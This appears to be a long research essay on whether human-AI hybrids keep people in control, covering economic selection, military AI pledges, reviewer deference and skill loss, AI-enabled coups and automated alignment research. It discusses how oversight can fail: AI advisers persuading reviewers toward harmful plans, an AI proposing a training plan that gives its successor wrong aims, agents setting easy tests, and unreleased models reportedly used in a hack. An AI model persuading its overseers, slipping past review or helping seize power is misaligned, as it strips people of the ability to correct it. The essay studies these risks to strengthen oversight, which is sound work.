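People can benefit from a company without working in it. Someone who owns 1 per cent of every company, hybrid or purely artificial, still owns 1 per cent of the total after the hybrids have disappeared. The selection formula applies to ways of organising work, so it has no direct effect on a shareholder who invests in the surviving companies.

In a related proposal, which Sotala and Yampolskiy summarise, the economist Robin Hanson suggests that humanity could "retire" if AIs obeyed the law and respected people's property, as workers today respect pensioners' savings. Even a small share of a vastly larger economy could make everybody rich. Hans Moravec thought that governments would also have to tax the machines to support people.

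Ownership mainly protects income, and only for those who own something. Even their share of total wealth can shrink. If human owners spend 4 per cent of their wealth each year while all other owners reinvest everything, human wealth halves relative to that of the other owners about every 17 years. If returns were very high, people could live well on far less than 4 per cent and keep nearly all of their share.

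Shareholders can also direct a company in principle, but if an AI runs it better without interference, those who interfere will earn less than those who don't, so the selection argument applies here too. Kulveit and colleagues add that some AIs may effectively own themselves. Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that a much more intelligent trading partner could respect everyone's property rights and still talk people into one bad deal after another until they had little left.

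### Comparative advantage

Economists have long known that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose an AI can draft 20 contracts or check 100 invoices in an hour, and a person can draft one contract or check ten invoices. The AI could draft two contracts in the six minutes it takes to check ten invoices, while the person could draft only one in the hour the same invoices would take. So the person should check invoices and leave the contracts to the AI.

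This guarantees that the person can still be useful, but not that she can earn a living. If she checks ten invoices an hour and an AI can check the same ten for $1, nobody will pay her more than $1 an hour. If AI becomes ten times cheaper, that limit falls to ten cents. A company also has to send her the invoices and handle her mistakes, and if that costs more than she saves, it won't hire her.

The economic historian Gregory Clark, whom Sotala and Yampolskiy quote, gives the example of Britain's working horses, whose number fell from 3.25 million in 1901 to fewer than two million by 1924 because engines had taken over much of the hauling. Every horse could have stayed employed at a low enough wage, but that wage wouldn't have covered their feed. Unlike horses, people can own property and vote, but those protections don't come from comparative advantage.

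### Work that limits the whole economy

The economist Pascual Restrepo reached a less gloomy result about wages in a 2025 model of an economy with AGI. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), he separates work that is essential for growth from work that isn't. In his definition, given in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), a task is essential, or a "bottleneck", if output can grow without limit only when the amount of that task, or the value of an extra unit of it, also grows without limit. Producing energy might qualify, while live theatre probably wouldn't.

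In Restrepo's model, AI eventually takes over all the bottlenecks, and growth then depends on computing power. A worker earns what the computing power needed to replace her could have produced elsewhere. Total wages end up at least as high as before AGI, but their share of the economy falls towards zero because the rest of the economy keeps growing. If total wages start at 60 per cent of national income and stay the same while the economy grows a hundredfold, they end at 0.6 per cent. Restrepo concludes that people would not be needed to raise living standards.

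This is good news about income, though many people's own pay can still collapse while the total stays stable. It also means workers lose influence, because a strike can't harm an economy that doesn't need them.

Other models are less reassuring even about pay. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, rank tasks by complexity and let machines take over more complex ones as technology improves. If there are always enough harder tasks for people to move to, wages may rise forever. If human abilities have a limit on this scale and machines reach it, wages collapse. Resources in fixed supply may make the fall worse. In a simplified version of the model in *Gradual Disempowerment*, wages rise at first and collapse before automation is complete, so a few years of rising wages would be weak evidence that the danger had passed.

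People would keep real power if they alone could do something essential. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* considers physical work, which has often been harder to automate than calculation. If computing power is limited, people keep such jobs wherever automation is expensive enough, but if it is unlimited, they keep them only if at least one essential physical task can't be automated at any price. The workers who did that task could stop the economy by refusing to do it. Robots are still poor at household chores, so this leverage may last a while, but nothing suggests it would be permanent.

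*Some Simple Economics of AGI* disputes Restrepo's conclusion and argues that people would be missed. It identifies the bottleneck as the cost of having people verify what AI has done, and concludes that people must move into setting aims, checking results and accepting liability to avoid a "hollow economy". These roles would give people real influence, but the argument is about what society needs and doesn't show that companies will pay for them. A company that skips verification saves money at once, while the harm may come later and to somebody else. Lean already checks proofs without human help, and similar tools would remove the bottleneck elsewhere.

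### Agreements among rivals

If every competitor keeps people in the work, none of them falls behind the others by doing so. Agreements to keep people in the work can therefore protect their real influence as well as their jobs. Hendrycks says that coordination on an unprecedented scale could prevent the competition his argument depends on.

An agreement doesn't have to include everybody at once. Suppose its members control 95 per cent of the world's resources and outsiders control the rest. With a growth gap of 0.05, the outsiders need 59 years to catch up, which is long enough to persuade or pressure them to join, but with a gap of 1 they need less than three years.

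The most important recent example is an agreement on military AI between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, who met in Shenzhen in November 2026. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying the next day that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview he said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" and that no major operation should be launched without a human involved.

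These are three different promises. The first would cover every decision to shoot down a rocket. The second would leave out minor actions, though nobody has defined "major". The third might only require a person to start an operation, which AI could then run. "Involved" is also vague, since it could mean choosing the target or pressing a button when told to.

Bessent gave this account in a television interview, which binds neither government. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the pledge will work.

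The two governments did make some promises about AI in statements they issued after a summit in Washington in September. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reports that they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, hold talks on AI in November, and sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces. A channel like this could stop an accident from turning into a war, but it doesn't oblige anyone to keep people in military decisions.

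Bessent said competition over AI would not affect the November understanding. But he also wanted American companies to keep their lead, and in the week of the summit the US government tightened restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expect these restrictions and an unfinished tariff deal to test the improved relations.

Checking compliance would be difficult even between friendly countries. Inspectors can count missile silos, but nobody outside a command centre can see whether an officer thought about an order before approving it. Either side could also remove the officer in minutes by changing the software. Sotala and Yampolskiy mention Carl Shulman's proposal to use AIs as inspectors. Each country would let the inspecting AI see everything, and it would report only violations, so neither side would have to reveal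 its secrets to the other. Both countries would have to trust the inspector, so much of the alignment problem would already have to be solved.

### Could integration be the stable outcome?

Contrary to the selection argument, some advocates of human-AI integration think people can keep a lasting role only through a close partnership in which each side depends on the other. They argue that companies gain by giving powerful AI more freedom, so they will not keep it as an obedient tool. Nor will companies keep it isolated, because that would make it much less useful. If AI rules outright, the advocates add, nothing guarantees people a place.

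The advocates want to make people and AI depend on each other. Their favourite example of such dependence is the mitochondrion, the part of a cell that releases energy from food. Its ancestors were free-living bacteria that came to live inside another cell more than a billion years ago, and now neither the mitochondrion nor its host cell can normally survive alone. For people and AI, the arrangement might, for instance, require several groups of people to approve any large transfer of money or use of weapons, and AIs might need regular human feedback to keep working.

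If every arrangement that sidelines people is excluded in advance, only partnership remains, but that doesn't show how likely partnership is. The case against the alternatives also applies to partnership, because if companies gain by freeing an AI from human control, they also gain by freeing it from a human partner.

The selection formula can test whether partnership is stable. Suppose every company is a close partnership and one of them removes its people. If it then grows more slowly, it shrinks relative to the others and partnership is stable. If it grows faster, others will copy it and partnership will break down. Stability therefore requires *d* to be zero or negative, either because people improve the results or because somebody punishes companies that leave them out. The proposed approval rules rely on such punishment, so they are another form of law or agreement and can fail in the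 same ways.

Biology doesn't help the thesis much either. Engineers can remove an AI's need for human approval more easily than a cell can replace its mitochondria. At least one single-celled organism, *Monocercomonoides*, has lost its mitochondria, and those that survive in other organisms have lost most of their independence. Human mitochondria have only 37 genes, while their bacterial ancestors probably had thousands, and the cell's nucleus now controls most of what they do. A human-AI partnership that developed the same way would be stable and still include people, but they would not be in charge.

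## Whether people in a hybrid still steer

People steer a human-AI hybrid when they choose the goals of its work and its direction at the decisive points. A hybrid could last for centuries without people steering it, but it protects human goals only if people can notice that the work has taken a bad direction and change it.

Suppose an AI proposes a training plan that would give its successor the wrong aims. A human reviewer can stop it only if she reads the relevant part, recognises the fault, and insists on a change although the AI disagrees. If she succeeds at each step 80 per cent of the time, she stops the plan only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51). So a hybrid can lose much of its value as a hedge even while the reviewer keeps all her formal powers.

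### Who steers a cyborg

Kees and janus claimed in *Cyborgism* that "the human is the only one steering" in the hybrids they proposed, because a base model has no aim of its own and the person chooses among its continuations in Loom.

Readers disputed this in the comments. One thought the claim captured something important but was false unless qualified, because steering also happens within each passage the model writes. The model has absorbed human values from its training text, and the characters it writes sometimes seem to pursue goals.

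Janus's own account supports this objection, because Loom, the tool that was supposed to keep the person in charge, came partly from the model's suggestion. During the early experiments, a character in a generated story interrupted a fight scene to explain how its reality was being woven. Janus had another character ask about this, and one branch produced an operating manual for a "Loom of Time", including its interface and the principles for using it. Janus later built Loom. Janus thinks the manual expressed an already half-formed idea and could not have appeared without janus's earlier choices. But janus had not foreseen a manual, and got far more out of the model than went in.

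A person who picks one of eight continuations ten times supplies 30 bits of information. If each continuation is 100 words long, the finished text contains roughly 5,000 bits, at five characters a word and one bit a character, so the person has chosen about 0.6 per cent of it. That may be enough to steer the text, just as ten turns can determine where a car goes. But she can pick only from the continuations she is shown. If 1 per cent of continuations take a direction she would want, a set of eight will include one less than 8 per cent of the time, and a set of a hundred about 63 per cent of the time. She can type the missing idea herself, but only if she has thought of it.

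Another commenter mainly objected that nobody can yet define what it would take for a person to stay in control of a cyborg that includes them. Kees (Nicholas Kees Dupuis) accepted that the definition was missing and agreed that this was important. He asked whether cyborgs were more worrying than other hybrids, since their whole purpose was to keep the person fully in control, and he thought a definition was critical to achieving that. He and janus had already warned in the post that people might build hybrids in which the human was not the source of direction, partly because nobody had made these ideas precise.

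The pair might also develop goals that neither part had. One commenter expected failure to look more like this than like a struggle for control. For example, a researcher might slightly prefer surprising passages and keep choosing them, and the model would continue in the same style. Each choice would make the next passage a little stranger, and after a few hours they could be developing a theory that the researcher would have dismissed at the start. The same commenter still thought cyborgs would be easier to align than AI in many ways, because the slow human part limits the harm the pair can do, though it also limits the pair's usefulness.

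Working closely with a model can also weaken users' sense of which thoughts are their own. One commenter who had worked this way described losing any barrier between their own thinking and the generated text. Janus had experienced this too and had designed interfaces to encourage it. In reply, Janus said that seeing several continuations side by side gives some protection because it shows how arbitrary each one is, but admitted to still being affected by passages that felt true.

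The claim that only the person steers is therefore too strong. It is more plausible that, when someone uses Loom, only the user has a steady aim. Even this weaker claim fails for most of today's hybrids, because they use trained agents that have tendencies of their own.

### Deferring to the AI

Help from an AI can make people more accurate overall but worse at catching its mistakes. In an October 2026 study of safety tasks, Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of help. Some raters saw a model's three best answers in random order, each with a short reason. Others worked through a task that the model had split into parts and mostly filled in.

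| Kind of help | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy where the model alone was wrong | Change where the model alone was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three candidate answers (Sonnet) | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% | +7.3 points |
| Parts filled in by the model (Gemini) | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% | +11.5 points |

Out of 1,000 questions, Gemini alone would get about 366 wrong. The raters' most common answer was right on about 132 of those without help and only about 80 with help, a drop of about 40 per cent. With help, they also got about 73 more right answers on questions that Gemini got right, so their total score rose. The higher total hides the drop on questions the AI got wrong, which is where a hedge needs people most.

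Raters tended to choose the candidate the model ranked first, even though they didn't know which of the three it was. On questions about deception, when that candidate was wrong and another was right, only 11 per cent of those who picked a candidate picked the right one. Raters' accuracy at recognising detailed unsafe plans by AI agents also fell, from 89.7 per cent to 81.2 with candidate answers and 84.9 with filled-in parts. Shi and colleagues present these results as comparisons between conditions and don't claim to have proved that the help caused the drop.

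Experiments that vary an AI's advice give better evidence of cause. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes three by Shaw and Nave, in which 1,372 people could consult an AI while solving reasoning problems. Accurate advice improved their results, and faulty advice made them less accurate than people with no AI. Consulting the AI also raised their confidence, even when it led them to a wrong answer. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", because the AI's answer replaces the person's judgement instead of supporting it.

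People who know they are unsure can at least ask for help or delay a decision. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people with access to an AI almost stopped giving that answer, although most of the AI's advice was wrong. Their average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 while their accuracy fell. Rewarding accuracy made them rely on the AI less and overrule it more often, so they still had some ability to judge for themselves that they had not been using.

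Deference varies widely between groups. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public followed incorrect AI advice in 9.0 per cent of cases and cadets at the West Point military academy in 3.9 per cent. The cadets were more resistant to bad advice but didn't seem readier to accept good advice. The radiologists who read knee scans had the opposite problem to Shi's raters, since they mostly kept their own wrong answers when the AI was right. A company therefore can't know whether its reviewers defer too much or too little until it tests them.

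### Being talked into it

An AI that can hold a conversation can also argue for its answer. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In most of the experiments, the adviser was a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it always argued for the right answer with some people and always for the wrong one with others. The fifth conversation was used to measure how much influence it had gained or lost.

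People who learned the correct answer after each conversation followed helpful models 67 per cent of the time and consistently wrong ones 21 per cent. Without this feedback, people followed helpful models 38 per cent of the time and consistently wrong ones 48 per cent, but this difference was not statistically reliable.

These results are worrying for alignment research, where feedback can take months. A reviewer may approve a training plan long before anyone finds out what aims the resulting model has. The AI's good record could make her more vulnerable to bad advice. In the experiments with feedback, models that had been right four times could still persuade people of a false answer. When Jones and colleagues compared AI advisers with human ones, people followed the AI 83 per cent of the time and the human 65 per cent, and having been helpful increased the AI's influence more than the human's.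 An AI that had been right about every routine matter might therefore have the most influence when it argued for something harmful.

The questions were hard, and students in a preliminary test got only 47 per cent of them right, so many people had little confidence in their answers to begin with. Experts might be harder to persuade on their own subject. Advisers were more persuasive when they argued for the correct answer, but only if the person had started out confident. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success, and people who enjoy thinking hard were the most difficult to persuade.

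### Losing the skill to check

A person also needs some skill in the work to recognise when an AI has done it badly. The best-known field evidence that AI erodes skill comes from colonoscopy, an examination in which doctors look for growths that can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence on whether this erosion happens. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, before and after the centres began to use AI routinely. The doctors found such growths in 28.4 per cent of these examinations before the change and 22.4 per cent after it.

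Chance is unlikely to explain the drop, because its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points. But each period lasted only three months, and differences in the patients or the season might explain some of the drop. Margondai and colleagues add that two related measures, including the detection of advanced growths, did not fall significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had lost skill.

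Randomised experiments show a similar effect over a much shorter time. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports three, in which 1,222 people worked on arithmetic or reading comprehension. Those with an AI did better at first, but when they lost access to it, they did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) reports that they then solved 57 per cent of the test problems on fractions, compared with 73 per cent for the others. The AI users had no warning that they would lose access, so frustration may explain part of the gap.

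How people use AI seems to affect their skills more than how often they use it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles before, during and after a period with a simulated assistant. Those who asked it for help did worse afterwards, but later skill depended more on how much they kept reasoning independently than on how many requests they made. All this evidence is short-term. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), which reviews such research, points out that surveys linking heavy AI use to weaker critical thinking don't establish that anyone's skill declined.

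Losing a skill is often harmless. Few people can still do long division quickly, but calculators rarely fail. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* treats delegation as harmless if the delegate is reliable and the lost skill matters only in limited situations. A hybrid meant as a hedge can't meet the first condition, because its purpose is to protect people when the AI turns out to be unreliable. A person reviewing the AI's work needs her skill most when the AI has failed, which may be years after she last used it.

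### Approving more than anyone can read

Even a skilled and stubborn reviewer can't object to something she hasn't read. At 250 words a minute, someone who reads for eight hours without a break gets through 120,000 words. If she supervises 20 agents and each produces 20,000 words of code, plans and reports a day, she can read 30 per cent of their work. Suppose she recognises 21 per cent of the faults she reads, about the rate at which Shi's assisted raters were right when the model was wrong. She would then catch about 6 per cent of all faults. She could catch more by choosing better what to read, but a person or a system would have to predict where the faults are likely to be.

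Even a little extra work can be enough to stop people correcting an AI. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people checked an AI's labels for data, and they were less likely to fix its errors if doing so took extra effort or if they already viewed AI favourably. It is less clear whether time pressure makes people defer more. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, notes that earlier research disagrees on this and that the answer may depend on the task.

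People may notice that they can't keep up but carry on anyway. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) reported that, in the last round of a long-running survey, use of AI for difficult problems was 74 per cent, while confidence in checking its work on complex tasks was only 59.1 per cent. Confidence is a poor measure of ability, but someone who doubts that she can check the work has good reason to want less of it, or more time to check it.

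### When the person's own values change

A reviewer might read everything, understand it and get her way, but want something different from what she wanted before she joined the hybrid. She still steers, but she may no longer protect the goals that people adopted the hedge to protect.

In the abstract of *Cyborg morals, cyborg values, cyborg ethics* (2003), Kevin Warwick, an engineer who experimented on himself with implants, highlights the possibility that cyborgs will act against humanity's interests. In *Transhumanism* (2016), he argues that a person who wears computerised glasses remains autonomous, but that when someone's nervous system is connected to a computer network, their moral decisions no longer come from a purely human source. He wonders whether such people would regard ordinary humans as humans now regard cows or chimpanzees.

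Warwick's experiments don't show that this happens. Surgeons implanted electrodes in a nerve in his arm, and he used them to control a robot hand across the Atlantic and exchange simple signals with his wife's nervous system. He reports gaining new abilities but doesn't report any change in his values. A chatbot that someone consults all day could also change what she wants, so the distinction between implants and other devices may matter less than he thinks.

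Warwick identifies a serious difficulty in judging such changes. He writes that he is happy with the situation as long as he himself is enhanced, but someone whose values had changed for the worse might be equally happy. One commenter on *Cyborgism* reported feeling most like themselves when their thoughts were intertwined with an AI's. That feeling may be accurate, but a person could have it whether she had become more capable of pursuing her goals or had acquired new ones.

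Nick Bostrom's essay *The Future of Human Evolution* describes a more extreme change. As Sotala and Yampolskiy summarise it, people might hand over many of their mental skills to external modules that are not conscious. The modules would give their users large advantages, so people who refused them would lose out. Eventually nobody in the system might experience anything, though the system could still produce excellent work. Adopting each module could make sense by itself, just as it makes sense to use a calculator.

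The argument assumes that the modules are unconscious and that people would replace the parts of themselves that matter as readily as the parts that do arithmetic. Both assumptions are uncertain, though competition makes the second more likely. Bostrom also points out that humour, love and the enjoyment of literature were useful in the human past but might not be useful to uploaded minds, which could gradually lose them.

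Closer connections could make it unclear who is steering. Sotala and Yampolskiy discuss joining several brains the way the two halves of one brain are joined. If merged minds did better than separate ones, most people might eventually stop being distinct individuals. A rule that "a human must approve" would then be hard to apply.

People's values can change without loss. Earlier generations held views that most people now reject, and few would want their ancestors to have fixed human values permanently. If a hybrid is meant as a hedge, how the change came about matters. A researcher who changes her mind after hearing good arguments from several sides has still steered. But if she changed it because one AI chose which arguments she heard, or because a device altered her brain, the AI or the device's maker may have done the steering.

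### When steering gives a few people too much power

If people can steer a hybrid perfectly, a small group could use it to impose its goals on everyone else. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that advanced AI could give overwhelming military, economic or political power to the groups that control it.

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, argues that anyone who wants to seize power in a country has always needed soldiers, officials and others to help, and that AI could do those helpers' work. The risk is greater if leaders can make AI systems loyal to them personally, if somebody secretly builds in such a loyalty, or if only a few people have access to the most capable systems.

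Human helpers contribute to safety because any of them can refuse to join a plot and expose it. If a plot needs 1,000 people, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of refusing and exposing it, the chance that nobody does is about 1 in 23,000. If 20 people with AI agents can do the same work, that chance rises to 82 per cent. Similarly, Dupuis argues that dictators purge their inner circles because a large circle makes it easier for a rebel to find enough allies. AI agents would let them manage with a smaller circle.

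Real people don't decide independently, however. Many join whichever side they expect to win, which is how coups that needed thousands of soldiers have succeeded. Seizing power also takes physical force, and robots are still far from replacing an army. The plotters' opponents would probably have AI too. These objections make a takeover less likely, but they weaken if one group gains a large lead in AI or if military robots improve.

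Among hybrids, the danger comes from small ones. A purely artificial system that obeyed one owner would be worse, since it would need no helpers, while a hybrid that needed hundreds of people with a real power to refuse would be safer than either. But involving those people takes time and money, so the cheapest hybrids may also be the easiest to misuse. A commenter on *Cyborgism* saw no simple technical remedy, arguing that people with unlimited power tend to behave badly and that building limits into an enhanced person would mean solving the alignment problem with a human brain added.

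### Is a person easier to hold to account?

Defenders of hybrids can accept most of these problems and still prefer to keep people involved. People have long experience of judging one another's motives. A court can question an engineer, compare her account with her colleagues' and punish her if she was careless, but fining a language model would serve no purpose. People also work more slowly than AI, which gives others time to notice what they are doing.

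Accountability can improve decisions as well as assign blame. In the "I don't know" experiment, people who stood to gain from being accurate overruled the AI more often. The paper also cites earlier research in which holding people responsible for accuracy made them less likely to follow a machine's bad recommendation. A company could therefore reward reviewers for the faults they find instead of the number of proposals they approve.

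But it can hold a reviewer responsible only for mistakes that someone discovers. If she relied on the AI's explanation, she may only be able to repeat it when a court asks why she approved the plan. Her reasons are also hidden in her brain, while an agent can leave a full record of its actions. And if she never had time to read what she signed, punishing her would protect the people who gave her the job more than the public.

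Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argues that nobody can fully control advanced AI, and that partial safety is not good enough when humanity's survival is at stake. If he is right, adding a person can't make such an AI safe. A hybrid could still be a useful hedge, because a hedge only has to improve the odds, and people might use the extra time it gives them to decide against building the AI. But it would be a mistake to build a more dangerous system because a person was there to supervise it.

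### How to tell steering from formal approval

A reviewer's approval rate is nearly useless as evidence of whether she still steers. If she approves 99 proposals in 100, she may have read them all and found one fault, or she may have stopped reading. To find out, her employer can slip in proposals with known faults. If she approves 98 per cent of the good proposals and 95 per cent of the faulty ones, her review makes almost no difference to what goes ahead. The test can be small. If she misses all 30 planted faults, she very probably catches fewer than one in ten faults of that kind.

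Shi's method applies the same idea to ordinary work by scoring people separately on the questions the AI gets wrong. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes a more specific measure of deference: how often a wrong AI output leads someone to abandon a correct judgement. This requires people to record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Regular sessions without the AI would show whether people were losing the skill to judge for themselves.

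Catching faults is only part of steering, because people must also choose the direction. Suppose ten pairs of researchers use the same model and starting material, but the two members of each pair have opposite aims. Judges who don't know who did what then try to match each result to its aim. If they do no better than chance, the researchers' aims made no visible difference. A judge who guessed would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten pairs right, so a perfect score would be strong evidence that people had steered.

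Supporters of cyborgism could run this test with Loom and add a group in which software picks branches at random. To test the stronger claim that only the person steers, they would also have to change the model while keeping the people and their aims the same. If different people kept reaching similar conclusions with one model and other conclusions with another, the models would be steering too.

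Detecting changes in values takes a longer test. Before joining a hybrid, people could list the changes in their own views that they would regard as a warning. A year later, someone outside the hybrid could compare the list with what those people now want. The outsider should not depend on the same AI.

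## The argument that hybrids matter in the early phases of rapid AI progress

Kulveit and Hadshar argue in *Cyborg periods* that a hybrid that lasts only a few years could still have permanent effects, even if competition then removes its people or they stop directing it. They consider each field of work separately instead of looking for a single moment when AI overtakes people.

### Three stages and why their order matters

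A field starts in its human period, when AI helps a little at most. It then enters its cyborg period, when teams of people and AI do best because the two have different strengths. In its final period, the AI period, people contribute almost nothing or make the results worse. Most fields would go through both transitions, but some may never reach the AI period and others may skip the cyborg period.

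AI changes some fields sooner than others, partly because it improves fastest where success is quick to measure, as in chess. Negotiators, by contrast, may wait years to learn whether a treaty works.

Kulveit and Hadshar argue that the order of the transitions could determine how well things go. If AI improves human coordination before it takes over AI research, people could use fairly narrow AI systems to negotiate limits on more powerful ones, and perhaps form a coalition strong enough to enforce those limits. If AI takes over AI research first, more powerful AI arrives while governments still negotiate at their old speed. It would also help if AI sped up alignment research before capabilities research.

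Persuasion could disrupt either plan. A new ideology might lead governments to nationalise AI companies, or convince people that handing power to AI is virtuous. Kulveit and Hadshar add that specialists tend to see the transition in their own field as decisive, so researchers may underestimate how much automated persuasion could change which ideas people pursue.

Acceleration can reverse an order that looked safe. Suppose that, at today's pace, alignment research needs another *L*<sub>a</sub> months and a dangerously capable AI is *L*<sub>c</sub> months away. If AI speeds up the two kinds of research *s*<sub>a</sub> and *s*<sub>c</sub> times, alignment comes first only if

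*L*<sub>a</sub>/*s*<sub>a</sub> < *L*<sub>c</sub>/*s*<sub>c</sub>.

If alignment needs 24 more months of work and the dangerous AI is 36 months away, alignment will be ready a year early. But if AI doubles the speed of alignment research and quadruples the speed of AI research, alignment will take 12 months and the dangerous AI will arrive in nine.

Kulveit and Hadshar think even a brief cyborg period could be pivotal, because people working with AI have more power than people ever had without it, can see much more clearly what very advanced AI will be like, and will probably make the key decisions about deploying it. Once AI alone is clearly stronger, it may be too late to change course. Kulveit and Hadshar acknowledge that the extra power could equally well increase inequality or go into something dangerous. They expect these periods to feel like crises, so they want people to practise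 working in human-AI teams beforehand.

Their argument rests on four premises:

1. For some time, hybrids outperform both people alone and AI alone in fields that matter.
2. Decisions with lasting effects fall within that time.
3. People can direct the hybrids' extra power towards reducing risk.
4. What they achieve survives once AI alone is stronger.

### Where the main fields stand at the end of 2026

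In 2023, Kulveit and Hadshar put alignment research and high-level organisational decisions in the human period; programming, visual art and trading in the cyborg period; and chess, go and shogi in the AI period. They were right about chess for practical purposes, but two of their other examples have dated. Alignment research has left the human period, and programming now looks close to the end of its cyborg period, at least in teams where agents write all the code and people only plan and review.

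| Field | Stage in December 2026 | What people still add |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | Cyborg period | Choosing what to measure and which systems to scale up |
| Alignment research | Cyborg period, but perhaps AI period for faults with good tests | Choosing the tests and judging what the results mean |
| Persuasion | Perhaps AI period for short conversations | Choosing the aim and the audience |
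| Coordination | Mostly human period | Nearly everything |
| Cyber defence | Probably cyborg period | Deciding what to protect and when to shut it down |

In AI research, agents tend to set easy tests for other AIs. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had an agent design benchmarks, which are standard tests of what AI can do. Claude Opus 5, which had no part in the design, scored 98 out of 100 on the benchmark that the agent made unaided. It scored 83 when a person told the agent in one sentence to test whether AI can judge authors' replies to peer reviewers, and 66 when the person wrote detailed instructions and picked the source material as well. For a benchmark about avoiding research ideas that have already failed, detailed instructions lowered the score only from 91 to 84.

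The unaided result comes from a single run on a subject the agent chose. The detailed instructions also came with better sources, so the study can't show how much of the gain came from human judgement. Nobody built the same benchmarks without AI, so it also can't show whether the hybrid beats people alone. It probably does, because the work is so laborious. Li and colleagues expect these results to change as models improve.

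People have lost much of their role in alignment research within a year. Anthropic tested Claude agents on the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker one as its teacher, which stands in for people supervising AI more capable than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its teacher, and 1 means it reaches its full ability. *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days, and that the agents then reached 0.97 in five more days, for about $18,000.

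*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the full report on this experiment by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, concludes that automating such research is already practical. But the results did not hold up in production, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*. In April, the newsletter Import AI (2026) wrote that people's only meaningful role in the work had been to propose research directions.

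By August that role looked doubtful too. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents train measurable faults, such as deception and flattery, out of models. The agents did about equally well in 30 runs that started from an experienced researcher's idea and 30 in which they chose their own direction. Their best methods also beat the best human idea on all seven faults for which people had proposed ideas, after 6.4 hours on average. That comparison favours the agents, because it sets the best of roughly 150 attempts against ideas that the researchers had no chance to test and improve.

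Human direction helped the benchmark-building agent but not the August agents. This is probably because the August agents worked towards tests that people had already chosen, while the benchmark-building agent had to decide what to test. Alignment research may already be in its AI period for faults that have a good test, but people can still help decide what is worth measuring.

There is less evidence for the other fields. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, people followed AI advisers more often than human ones, so AI may already be the better persuader in a short conversation. The experiments didn't include human advisers assisted by AI, so they can't show whether persuasion had a cyborg period. Coordination has changed least. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, for example, still reached their understanding on military AI in person.

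The evidence for cyber defence is indirect. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that unreleased models were responsible for a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Attacks at machine speed give defenders a strong reason to automate their responses, but someone still has to decide whether stopping an attack is worth shutting down a hospital's computers.

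So cyborg periods exist in at least two of the most important fields. But AI research is much further through its transitions than coordination is, and this order is more dangerous than the reverse.

### Decisions that can't wait for better AI

Some people would leave the important decisions to later AI. They argue that if superintelligence has the wrong goals, earlier decisions about other problems won't matter, and if it has the right goals, it will solve those problems better than any hybrid. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) accept this argument for some problems. For example, there is little point in searching by hand for drugs that AI will soon find much faster.

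Other problems arise too early to leave to later AI. Someone could use AI of intermediate ability to seize control of a country or an AI company, and later AI could not restore the balance of power if the new rulers controlled it. Opportunities to influence lasting rules can also close. Governments are setting rules on autonomous weapons now, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major agreements on the use of outer space by around 2027. The last significant space agreement has been in force, almost unchanged, for nearly 60 years.

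Some deals are possible only while nobody knows who will win the race to superintelligence. The United States and China, for example, could each promise now to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it wins. Most governments would rather have a guaranteed 20 per cent of future power and resources than a one-in-five chance of getting everything and a four-in-five chance of getting nothing. Once one country has won, it no longer has this reason to share.

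People would have to make such decisions quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of the last century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. AI advisers could help, but the people they advise would still think at their usual speed.

AI developers already face a decision of this kind. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates told Mills that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe anyone can release the stronger models safely. Staff disagree about whether to release future models, keep them inside the companies or stop training new ones.

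Whether companies release their best models would affect who can work in the most powerful hybrids. If the companies keep these models to themselves, only their own staff can use them for alignment research, while outside researchers and governments have to use weaker ones. The same staff could use them to build the next model, which would widen the gap. Releasing the models would spread the benefits but also the opportunities for misuse. A company can later withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't undo what people have already done with it.

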